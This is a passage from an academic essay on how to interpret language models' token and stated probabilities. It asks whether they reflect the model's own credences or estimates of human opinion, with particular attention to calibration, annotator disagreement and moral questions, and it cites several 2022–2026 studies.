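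In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked whether the chat format was the cause. They tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They gave the post-trained models the questions both as plain text and as a chat. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat |
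|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training itself added 0.13 to the error on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy rose at the same time. The smaller Gemma model went from 49% to 58% correct while its error rose to 0.42.

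The same researchers found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put identical answers in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's turn, depending on how they measured it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. When they asked about each of a question's four options separately, the confidences summed to well over 100%, reaching about 315% with one measure. Only one of the four options can be right, so these numbers cannot all be reasonable degrees of belief.

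These findings fit badly with the Minimal Assent Connection. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs, yet base models have the probabilities that most resemble good credences. Post-trained models may have credences and be overconfident, as many people are, but then calibration provides little evidence that their token probabilities reveal what they believe.

Good calibration also would not establish that the uncertainty a model states reflects its own degrees of belief. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) started with a post-trained model whose stated uncertainty had a calibration error of 42%. They rewarded it for stating numbers close to a target calculated from how much the model's sampled answers varied. The error fell to about 7%, and from 32% to 3% on mathematics problems that were not part of the training.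 The new numbers are much more useful, but a model could have learned to produce them without any change in how confident it is.

### Keeling and Street's objections

Keeling and Street make three claims about statements such as "the model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*". First, they claim that researchers generally mean these statements literally. Some researchers want to build honest models and worry that a model could imitate a well-calibrated expert without reporting its own confidence. This worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own.

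Their second claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that this is unproven. They use "credences" to mean mental states of the same kind that people have, which help to cause behaviour. The best argument they find is that credences might explain abilities such as navigating a simulated environment from text alone. Researchers can also train a small separate network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and it does better than chance. But the internal activity could carry this information without being a belief. For example, the network could be detecting desires that happen to correlate with the truth.

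The third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong numbers. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, it may by chance write "95%" in one conversation and "80%" in the next, so no single reply reliably shows its credence. Repeating the question many times reduces this problem, but how often each answer appears then depends on the temperature and other sampling settings, which the user chooses, whereas a credence should be a fact about the model.

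Using token probabilities avoids the sampling, but it requires a rule for converting probabilities of tokens into credences in propositions. Keeling and Street consider several such rules and arrive at the same formula as the Minimal Assent Connection. They reject it because of replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". These express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do, so they should count, but there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 on "yes" with one of 0.12 on "probably".

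Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for excluding hedged replies, but excluding them can produce strange results. Suppose a model's answer is "probably not" with probability 0.95, "yes" with 0.04 and "no" with 0.01. The formula gives the model a credence of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80, even though its answer is nearly always "probably not". The formula is most reliable when hedged replies are rare.

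A model can also assign different probabilities to "yes" when the same question is worded differently, as in "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Choosing one of these probabilities as the model's credence would be arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings might help, but Keeling and Street would want a reason to think that the average is the model's credence.

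They are less concerned about the sampling settings, because a temperature of 1 with no limit on which tokens can be sampled reproduces the probabilities learned in training and so isn't arbitrary. This removes a source of distortion but doesn't explain why an answer's frequency should equal the model's confidence in it. A person who is 95% sure that Fincher directed the film does not name another director in five conversations out of a hundred. The 2022 result for the post-trained Anthropic model complicates this further, because the model's probabilities matched its accuracy at a temperature of 2.5, not 1.

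### Predicting decisions from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined whether models have credences at all. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief, it should show up in many different kinds of answers. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a numerical probability, ratings on a scale, and decisions such as whether to take a bet.

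They then inferred a single number z, between 0 and 1, from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumed relationship was

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), β is positive, and α and β are the same for every case. For the most capable models, which included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the predictions ranked a pair of outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Their decisions also changed when the researchers described the same odds differently, for instance as a bet instead of as the costs of two kinds of error. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

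The method partly answers the objection about wordings because it treats each answer as a noisy measurement of one underlying number, so no single prompt has to reveal the credence exactly. Whether that number is a belief depends on what beliefs are. Some philosophers think a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, and they should find these results persuasive. Keeling and Street take beliefs to be mental states that cause behaviour, so they could accept every result and still ask for evidence about what goes on inside the model.

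The results are less favourable to token probabilities. In the best models, the model's own stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance obtained from all the other outputs. As models became more capable, their decisions came closer to following a threshold, with "no" below it and "yes" above it, which corresponds to a large β in the formula. If α is 0 and β is 1, a model with a z of 0.60 says "yes" with a probability of 0.60. If β is 10, it says "yes" with a probability of 0.98. Reading the probability of "yes" as the credence would then make a mildly confident model look almost certain. The models were making decisions, not answering direct questions about whether something is true, but a model that answers direct questions in the same way would have the same problem.

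A model may not have just one credence in a proposition. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. So when a model reasons before it answers, some of the apparent uncertainty across conversations may be disagreement between conclusions that are each fairly settled.

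### What carries over to moral propositions

The Minimal Assent Connection applies unchanged to moral propositions, since a question like "Is it the case that eating meat is morally acceptable?" has assenting and dissenting replies like any other. But post-trained models often avoid taking sides on such questions, and the formula discards noncommittal replies. If a model assents with a probability of 0.03, dissents with 0.01 and otherwise replies that it depends, the formula gives it a credence of 0.75 based on only 4% of its replies. "It depends" may also be the right answer, since the question leaves open which animals are eaten and what the alternatives are.

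The main support for this reading, calibration on factual questions, is harder to extend to moral questions. Those have no answer key, so one would have to assume that a method that works for trivia also works for morality. Calibration does not reliably transfer even between factual subjects. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a trivia question, and its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the overconfidence they found extends to subjective questions.

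If Nakkiran and colleagues are right that base models are calibrated because training matches their probabilities to the answers found in text, then good calibration on factual questions cannot show which reading is correct for moral ones. When the question is what the capital of France is, the usual answer in text is also the correct one, so a model that matches the text will be calibrated about the facts. When the question is whether eating meat is wrong, the same process would match the model's probabilities to how often writers give each answer, as the population reading predicts. Kadavath and colleagues say their questions are about whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

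Tests of coherence don't need an answer key. One can check whether a model's credences in a moral claim and its negation sum to 1, and whether they stay the same when the wording changes. Smolin and Wilder's method could also work, because it compares a model's answers with one another. Bets would have to be replaced, since nobody could settle them, but one could ask the model whether to ban a practice, given how bad it would be to ban something acceptable or allow something wrong. Failing these tests would count against the credence reading. Passing them would show that the answers are based on a single number, but that number could still be an estimate of what most people think, if the model relied on it consistently.

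How the number responds to evidence might be more informative. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were more confident when the prompt contained evidence that supported the answer and less confident when the evidence was irrelevant, although they did not follow Bayesian updating. On a moral question, a credence should respond to a good argument, such as one based on new findings about what fish can feel, while an estimate of public opinion should respond to a new poll. If a model's answer moved a lot with the poll but hardly at all with the argument, the model would not seem to be reporting its own moral beliefs.

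### From verdicts on acts to credences in moral theories

Rules such as maximising expected choiceworthiness need credences in whole moral theories, but most questions that researchers put to models concern single acts, including those in MoralChoice, a survey of models' choices in moral scenarios. In principle, one can get from acts to theories. Suppose that a model spreads its credence over a set of theories, that exactly one of them is true, and that each theory either permits or forbids each act. Then coherence requires that

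cr(the act is permissible) = Σ c(t), summed over the theories t that permit it

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and all the c(t) sum to 1. Each act on which the theories disagree gives an equation, and enough equations determine the credences.

Three theories that Szabo and Modgil describe provide an example. Under utilitarianism, people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Under deontology, they should follow moral rules, whatever the consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, they should follow rules in ordinary situations and work out the consequences in new ones. Suppose that only utilitarianism permits breaking an ordinary promise for a small gain in well-being, and that the model's credence that this is permissible is 0.2. Its credence in utilitarianism must then be 0.2. Suppose also that both kinds of utilitarianism permit breaking a rule in an unforeseen emergency,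 that deontology does not, and that the model's credence that this is permissible is 0.5. Its credence must then be 0.3 in two-level utilitarianism and 0.5 in deontology.

With real models, the list of theories may be incomplete. If a fourth theory agreed with two-level utilitarianism about both acts, the 0.3 could be split between these two theories in any proportion, and determining the split would require an act on which they disagree. The equations may also have no solution if the model's credences are incoherent, as the results on negation suggest they often are. One would then have to look for the credences that fit best.

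Uncertainty about ordinary facts can look like moral uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can reach only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains a stock of insulin that will save many people if a military blockade continues. Suppose that saving the insulin is right only if utilitarianism is true and the blockade continues, and that the model has a credence of 0.3 that saving it is right. The model could have a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and be sure that the blockade will continue, or have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and think the blockade has an even chance of continuing. Stipulating the facts in the prompt may not remove this ambiguity, because people often bring their own doubts to stipulated dilemmas, such as doubts about who the potential victims are, and a model trained on their writing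 may do the same.

Whether the question asks for a verdict or a choice also matters. In the earlier example, eating meat scored +1 if acceptable and −10 if not, while abstaining scored 0. A model that followed the rule would abstain unless its credence that eating meat is acceptable was above 10/11, or about 0.91, so it would abstain at a credence of 0.1 and also at 0.9. To recover credences from choices, one would also need to know how much the model thinks is at stake under each theory.

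Szabo and Modgil raise a different possibility, that a theory's weight should vary from act to act. They would give utilitarianism less weight in the insulin case than in the patient case, because a small robot cannot reliably predict how long a blockade will last. Their weights are population shares, adjusted for how well each theory suits the situation. But if a model weighed theories this way, its verdicts on different acts would not reflect a single set of credences.

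One could instead ask the model directly whether utilitarianism is true and compare its reply with the credence inferred from its verdicts. Agreement would be some evidence that the credences are real, and disagreement would show that at least one measure is wrong. Smolin and Wilder's method could provide another check. In their factual cases, representing the underlying belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. A model's credences over three moral theories would take two numbers to describe, since the third follows from the other two. If the model's verdicts on acts came from those credences, two numbers should predict them clearly better than one.

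## The case for keeping the two quantities apart

The credence reading and the population reading give different meanings to the same set of numbers. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan and colleagues argue that one distribution cannot represent both the model's own credences and its predictions of human opinion well. They wrote about text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech", but the argument applies to any model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers.

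### Two meanings of calibration

Let f(k; x) be the probability that a model gives to answer k on question x, and let the model's prediction be the answer with the highest probability. The probabilities match the model's chance of being correct if, for every q between 0 and 1,

Pr(the prediction is correct | its probability is q) = q

The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from meeting this condition. The probabilities match human label frequencies if, for every question x and every answer k,

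Pr(a person gives answer k | the question is x) = f(k; x)

The condition on correctness pools all the questions on which the model is equally confident, whereas the condition on frequencies applies to each question separately and doesn't require the question to have a correct answer.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 factual questions, and 80 of these answers are correct. The model meets the condition on correctness perfectly. Suppose also that everyone in a survey chose the model's top answer on 50 of the questions, and 60% of people chose it on the other 50. The human share averages 80%, the same as the model's probability, but the two differ by 0.2 on every question.

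Common definitions of calibration fit both conditions. Baan and colleagues quote Desai and Durrett's 2020 definition, under which events that a model gives a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The event could be that the model's prediction is correct, or that a person picks a given answer. Another definition refers to the "true probabilities of correct class assignments", but doesn't specify whether a model or a human annotator assigns the classes. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.70 on the question about eating meat, someone could call it calibrated because 70% of a country's adults agree. Someone else could mean that 70% of the moral claims it rates at 0.70 are true, though there is no agreed way to count the true ones.

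Baan and colleagues propose that the distribution should represent people's answers, and that developers should represent the model's chance of error by other means. They argue that standard classifier training fits a single function from texts to label probabilities. Those probabilities can reflect that a text could get several labels, but not that the function itself might be wrong.

Developers can estimate the chance of error separately in several ways. They can train a second model to predict where the main one goes wrong, using clues such as the main model's probabilities and features of the input. They can also train several copies from different random starting points and see where their answers differ, or measure how far a new question is from anything in the training data. To test such an estimate, they can have the system decline questions with a high estimated chance of error and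 check whether it does better on the rest.

The proposal has an exception for datasets whose guidelines require annotators to apply one fixed interpretation. Any remaining disagreement is then a mistake rather than a difference of view, so developers can safely train the probabilities to track correctness.

Representing people also requires data that classifier developers often lack. Most datasets record only one label per text, it is unclear how many labels are enough, and annotators' careless mistakes can look like real disagreement. Opinion surveys have thousands of respondents per question, but a problem that Baan and colleagues raise applies to them too, because an average over a whole population may not describe any of the groups in it.

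### A perfect predictor of votes with a poor calibration score

The two conditions can conflict badly, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people read each pair of sentences and judged whether the second was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the first. For the pair "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 people chose correct, 31 neither and 34 incorrect.

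The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a standard dataset for this task and tested it on about 1,500 ChaosNLI pairs. They compared it with an imaginary predictor, the oracle, which gives each label its exact share of the 100 votes. They counted the majority's label as correct when calculating accuracy and calibration error. The table also includes RoBERTa with its temperature raised to 2.

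| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average difference in entropy from the votes | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Share of pairs with the labels ranked as people ranked them | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

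The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three and a perfect score on everything else. If people split 70/30 between two labels on each of 100 pairs, the oracle gives the majority label a probability of 0.7 every time, and that label always counts as correct. Its confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is 1, so its calibration error is 0.3.

In the real data, too, the oracle's accuracy is 1 at every level of confidence, so its error is 1 minus its average confidence. An error of 0.25 means that the most popular label got about 75% of the votes on average. To reduce the error to zero, the oracle would have to give the majority label a probability of 1 on every pair. On the pair about the loom, its distribution would then be at a total variation distance of 0.65 from that of the people it is supposed to predict.

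The size of the conflict depends on the dataset. ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which five earlier annotators had disagreed, with at most three choosing the same label. On pairs where nearly everyone agrees, the oracle's confidence would be close to 1 and the conflict would almost vanish. Contested moral questions are more like the pairs in ChaosNLI.

Wagner and Abend object to the 2022 paper's assumption that a predictor of the exact vote shares should count as perfectly calibrated. In their view, this confuses the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if 11 judges each had an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 92% of the time, so a confidence of 0.7 in the majority's answer would be too low. This is a fair criticism of the word "calibrated", but the conflict in the table remains whatever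 one calls the oracle, because no set of probabilities can match both a 70/30 split and a majority label that is always correct.

### Changing the target

Raising RoBERTa's temperature cut its calibration error by more than three quarters but brought its predictions barely any closer to the human votes. The model made very large errors on fewer pairs, but it also matched fewer pairs perfectly. To see how good a realistic predictor could be, Baan and colleagues also built predictions from random samples of 20 of the 100 votes on each pair. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than those of the samples, even at the higher temperature.

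The choice of target matters even when the method of adjustment stays the same. In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) treated predicting the distribution of human judgements as a separate task and used 100 extra examples to adjust a model's temperature. On one part of ChaosNLI, the model's average divergence from the human votes (0 is a perfect match) was 0.19 when they used the examples' full vote shares and 0.37 when they used only the majority labels. Ten examples with full vote shares also gave 0.19, a closer match than 100 examples with only majority labels.

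One could try to remove the conflict by redefining correctness. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confidence with the answer of one randomly drawn annotator instead of the majority's answer. If people split 70/30, a random annotator gives the majority answer 70% of the time, so the oracle's confidence of 0.7 has zero error.

They demonstrated the difference with simulated data in which annotators agreed on two groups of items and split 70/30 on a third. Adjusting the temperature to fit the majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against labels from randomly drawn annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%. A developer who looked only at the majority labels would think the model had improved.

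This approach works well when the aim is to predict people. But it makes the confidence score an estimate of the share of people who would give an answer, so users can't also read it as the probability that the answer is true. Tao and colleagues' examples include skin lesions, which dermatologists may classify differently even when they look at the same photograph. If 70% of them call a lesion malignant, a confidence of 0.7 is the right probability that the next dermatologist will call it malignant, but a biopsy could show that most of them were wrong.

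Written confidence scores raise the same problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech and give a confidence from 0% to 100%. They compared the confidence scores with four kinds of agreement. The calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.10 against the same model's labels in another run, and between 0.05 and 0.06 against its labels when the task had a different layout. Against the majority of human annotators, it was 0.16 for offensive language and 0.11 for hate speech. Against an individual annotator, it was 0.22 for offensive language and 0.16 for hate speech.

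The scores therefore predicted whether a model would repeat its answer much better than they predicted whether people would agree with it. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a confidence score "has no target-independent interpretation". A model could predict its own future answers well but be poor at identifying the truth or predicting public opinion.

A model's stated confidence also doesn't reliably show how divided people are. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models with the spread of five annotators' scores for the politeness of 498 texts. The strongest correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was one task with few annotators per text, so it can't show that the two are unrelated in general, but it is a reason to be wary of using a model's confidence to find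 controversial questions.

The distinction is useful in content moderation. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on cyberbullying, notes that a model's own uncertainty can be used to choose which comments a human moderator sees, but that it is unclear whether disagreement between annotators would be a better signal. Moderators might all agree about a comment that the model is uncertain about. If they disagree about a comment, it may need a policy decision, since sending it to one more person would only add another vote.

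### What an estimate of 50% leaves out

A model's population estimate can be ambiguous even when it is kept separate from the model's chance of error. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A model may give heads a probability of 50% because it has determined that the coin is fair, or because the coin is strongly biased and the model can't determine in which direction.

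The same can happen with public opinion. Suppose one model has data from a good survey and assigns probability 1 to the claim that 50% of a country's adults call eating meat acceptable. A second model assigns probability 0.5 to the share being 10% and 0.5 to it being 90%. Both models give a probability of 0.5 that a randomly chosen adult would answer "acceptable".

The variance of the answer shows what the two models have in common and where they differ. Count "acceptable" as 1 and "not acceptable" as 0. If the share who say "acceptable" is p, the variance of one person's answer is p(1 − p), the measure of disagreement that *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses. If the model is unsure of p and its average estimate is m, the total variance splits into two parts:

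m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both models. The right side is different:

| What the model knows | Disagreement among people | Uncertainty about the share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share is 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The share is 10% or 90%, with even odds | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For the second model, the disagreement is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 whichever share is true. Both possible shares are 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so the variance from not knowing the true share is 0.4² = 0.16. A new survey could remove the 0.16 but not the 0.09, because people would still disagree after being counted. Researchers often use the term epistemic uncertainty for the part that more information can remove and aleatoric uncertainty for the part that it can't.

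Ordinary calibration doesn't distinguish the two models. If each gave a probability of 0.5 on many questions of its own kind, about half of the people would answer "acceptable" across each set, and both models would look perfectly calibrated. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about two sets of cases that both average one half. Second-order calibration, a stronger standard, also requires a model to output how much the true share varies around its estimate, and this figure must be right on average.

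Johnson and colleagues found a way to obtain this figure by having a model predict pairs of answers. The model predicts one person's answer, then sees that answer and predicts a second person's. A model that already knows the share learns nothing from the first answer. The title compares this to an exam, where an expert has no reason to look at a neighbour's paper. The amount by which the prediction moves then gives the uncertainty about the share:

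variance of p = P(first says "acceptable") × [P(second says it | first said it) − P(first says it)]

For the model that gives a 50% share probability 1, the second prediction stays at 0.5 and the variance is 0. The other model should change its prediction a lot after a first answer of "acceptable", because that answer is nine times as likely if the share is 90% as if it is 10%. Its probability for the 90% share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so its prediction for the second person becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The formula then gives a variance of 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, as in the table.

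The method depends on calibrated predictions of pairs, which Johnson and colleagues achieved by training the model on two human answers to each question. In tests on blurry images that people label differently, its variance estimates were more accurate than those of several existing methods. Survey data would suit similar training because every question has many respondents. A chatbot without this training might react to the first answer for other reasons, such as a tendency to repeat text from its prompt, and would then seem less sure of the share than it is.

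The variance can't replace the estimate itself. Shares of 20% and 80% both have a variance of 0.16, so a model could predict the right amount of disagreement and still swap the majority and the minority. Comparing entropy alone, as one measure in the 2022 study does, is therefore a weak test of a population estimate.

Uncertainty about the share is also different from a moral credence. If the model that was unsure whether the share was 10% or 90% sees a survey that puts it at 90%, its uncertainty about the public disappears, but it may be as unsure as before about whether eating meat is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues treat the opinion distribution and the uncertainty about it as separate tasks, but neither task includes judging whether the majority is right.

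The proposal by Baan and colleagues has a gap when applied to moral questions. If the distribution represents people, the model can err by misjudging how many people hold a view or by giving a false answer to the moral question. Anyone adding a separate estimate of "the model's chance of error" would have to specify which error it covers, and could collect training examples only for the error about people.

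### Three tasks and a biased coin

Wagner and Abend's argument rests on their distinction between modelling text, giving the best response and estimating the probabilities of events. Each task has its own ideal distribution, even when the possible answers are the same words.

The table shows the ideal output for each task, using the earlier coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The figure of 0.8 is invented to illustrate writers mentioning heads more often than it occurs.

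| Task | Example of a prompt | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling text | "The coin landed on" | "heads" with probability 0.8 |
| Giving the best response | "Guess how the coin will land." | "heads" with probability 1 |
| Estimating event probabilities | "How likely is the coin to land heads?" | the written reply "0.7" |

Text differs from the world because people don't write down everything they see. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models associated bananas with the colour green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite a finding that models favour "heads" even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. A base model that reproduced its training text perfectly would reproduce these patterns too.

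Asking a model about a text can be a different task from having it continue the text. In an example from Wagner and Abend, a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet". If 90% of writers continue with "are", a perfect model of text gives that word a probability of 0.9. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the correct reply is always "are", so its probability should be 1. Other researchers had expected the two prompts to produce identical probabilities and counted the gap as a fault in the model, but Wagner and Abend consider it unavoidable.

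Post-training moves a model further towards giving the best response. The example replies it trains on may not have the same mix of answers as ordinary text, and the rewards go to individual replies. If "heads" has the highest expected reward, the model maximises its reward by answering "heads" every time. In practice, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier distribution, so its answers keep some of their spread.

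The probability that a model gives a reply equals the probability of an event only if the model's estimate of the event is right and the model picks its replies at random in proportion to that estimate. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not train it to pick replies this way.

Wagner and Abend use this to reinterpret the overconfidence of post-trained models. Researchers usually call a model badly calibrated if it gives its answers a probability of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time. On their account, the model is concentrating probability on its best guess, so comparing the two figures is a category error. This fits the finding of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that post-training raises accuracy and calibration error together. The probabilities may still be useful as a sign of confidence. Because of the penalty for drifting, they probably mix information about the model's best guess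 with some of the spread from pretraining, and nobody has a general rule for separating the two.

### Asking for the probability in the reply

They conclude that, without a separately trained estimator, a user who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. They call this second-order prediction because the reply is itself a distribution. Its advantage is that the best reply now matches the true probability.

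A scoring rule makes this clear. Suppose a model states a probability r that the coin will land heads and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between r and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, a forecast of r for heads has an expected squared error of 0.30 at r = 1 and 0.21, the lowest possible value, at r = 0.7. The same desire for accuracy leads a guesser to say "heads" every time and a forecaster to write 0.7. The forecaster can write 0.7 in every conversation, so the randomness of sampling doesn't have to carry any information.

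Stated probabilities also spare researchers from deciding how to count hedged replies such as "probably heads", and let them specify which quantity they want. They can ask in one prompt what percentage of American adults consider eating meat acceptable, and in another how likely it is that eating meat is acceptable. With token probabilities, they would have to read both quantities from the same distribution over "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

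According to Wagner and Abend, defenders of token probabilities take one of two positions. Some think the probabilities of ordinary text are a reliable guide to events, perhaps after a simple correction. Others think token probabilities remain reliable even when the prompt asks for an answer. The best evidence on this side comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, whose base models, without being asked for a probability, gave answers about as often as those answers were correct.

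That result is a serious problem for the broad version of Wagner and Abend's claim. Their framework allows the probabilities of text to match those of events if the text consists of faithful reports, but they expect this only in toy settings, and general-knowledge questions are a much wider case. However, Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would lower its training penalty. They assume that pretraining brings large models to this point, which their experiments support but do not prove. Their proof also does not cover the post-trained reasoning models that most people now use.

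The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. A base model's token probabilities can be good estimates of correctness when the model answers directly and writers mostly give the true answer to the question. Few disputed moral questions can be shown to meet that last condition.

Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, though they cite evidence that token probabilities are even less well calibrated. Stated probabilities also tend to be crude. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), more than half of one model's confidence scores on a dataset were exactly 95%. Long replies are also difficult to handle this way, because a model asked for a story can't list every possible story with its probability.

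They regard these as limits of the models' knowledge and reasoning that better training could remove, not as faults in the aim. They suggest, among other things, that a model use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model of the problem and take the probabilities from that. It is reasonable to hope this will work for coins, illnesses and elections, because we can eventually check the stated probabilities against outcomes.

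Moral credences have no observable outcomes to score them against. The squared penalty rewards an honest 0.7 for a coin toss only because someone records how the coin lands. To train a model's stated moral credences, developers would need a substitute for that result. If they used human raters' approval or survey results, they would be training the model to report what people think, even if they called its answers credences.

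How a model is asked can also affect its answers and its stated confidence. When Reiter and colleagues requested a confidence score along with each label, the models labeled 2.3 percentage points more of the tweets offensive. Presenting six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the models' average confidence in these labels by 6.6 points. A stated credence in a moral claim could likewise depend on what else is in the prompt.

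One can test whether separate requests produce separate quantities. For each of several countries, one could ask a model what share of people there consider eating meat acceptable and, in the same conversation, how likely it is that eating meat is acceptable. The population estimates should differ between countries. If the stated credence rises and falls with them, even though the prompts contain the same moral considerations, it is probably a second estimate of opinion rather than the model's own credence.

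## What training makes the distribution represent

Training adjusts a network to improve a score, so the choice of score is evidence about what the resulting probabilities represent. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, which favours a form of the view that its answer distributions predict human opinion. Post-training scores whole replies, which can move the probabilities away from any population's answers without making them the model's own degrees of belief.

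### Why text frequencies are not survey shares

Pretraining favours matching the frequencies in text, so Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, infer that a base model should give each answer about as often as internet users do. They add that repeated training on the same text, or wording that hints at the answer, can disturb the match. For example, a question about meat written in the style of a vegan forum should get a vegan's answers, because that is how such pages continue.

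Differences in how often people write can make these frequencies a poor guide to a country's opinions. Suppose 80% of a country's adults accept eating meat, but only 5% of them ever write about it because most never think about the question. Of the 20% who object, 30% write about it. Writers who accept eating meat then make up 4% of all adults (0.80 × 0.05), and writers who object make up 6% (0.20 × 0.30). If each writes once, people who consider eating meat acceptable will have written 40% of the texts, half their share of the adult population.

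Wagner and Abend mention that people tend to leave the obvious unsaid and that text over-represents dominant perspectives. These two biases can skew text in opposite directions. Nobody knows how to correct raw text with weights, as pollsters do with survey responses, because that would require knowing how often the holders of each opinion write about it. A base model's distribution therefore estimates what people write and is only a rough guide to what they would tell a pollster.

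### How rewards concentrate probability

Post-training usually starts with example replies. The penalty works as it does in pretraining, so the model still learns frequencies, but now from replies that the developers collected. If every example about a contested question declines to take a side, a model that matches them perfectly will always decline, whatever the public thinks.

Developers then train the model on rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with the plain objective, the average reward of the model's replies:

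average reward = Σ P(reply) × r(reply)

If "acceptable" earns a reward of 1.0 and "not acceptable" earns 0.9, a model that splits its probability evenly averages 0.95, and a model that always answers "acceptable" averages 1.0. Any probability on "not acceptable" lowers the average, so the model with the highest average reward never gives that answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward preserving a distribution.

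Developers often counter this by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical, and the number β sets how much it counts. Under this objective, the best model gives each reply the probability

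P_new(reply) = P_start(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. That may sound like support for the credence reading, but the evidence is about which text makes a good reply, not about whether eating meat is acceptable.

The rewards often come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies a rater will prefer. In the usual version, the first reply's reward minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 55% of raters prefer "acceptable", the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with a probability of 0.62 on "acceptable" and 0.38 on "not acceptable". Each entry is the new probability of "acceptable".

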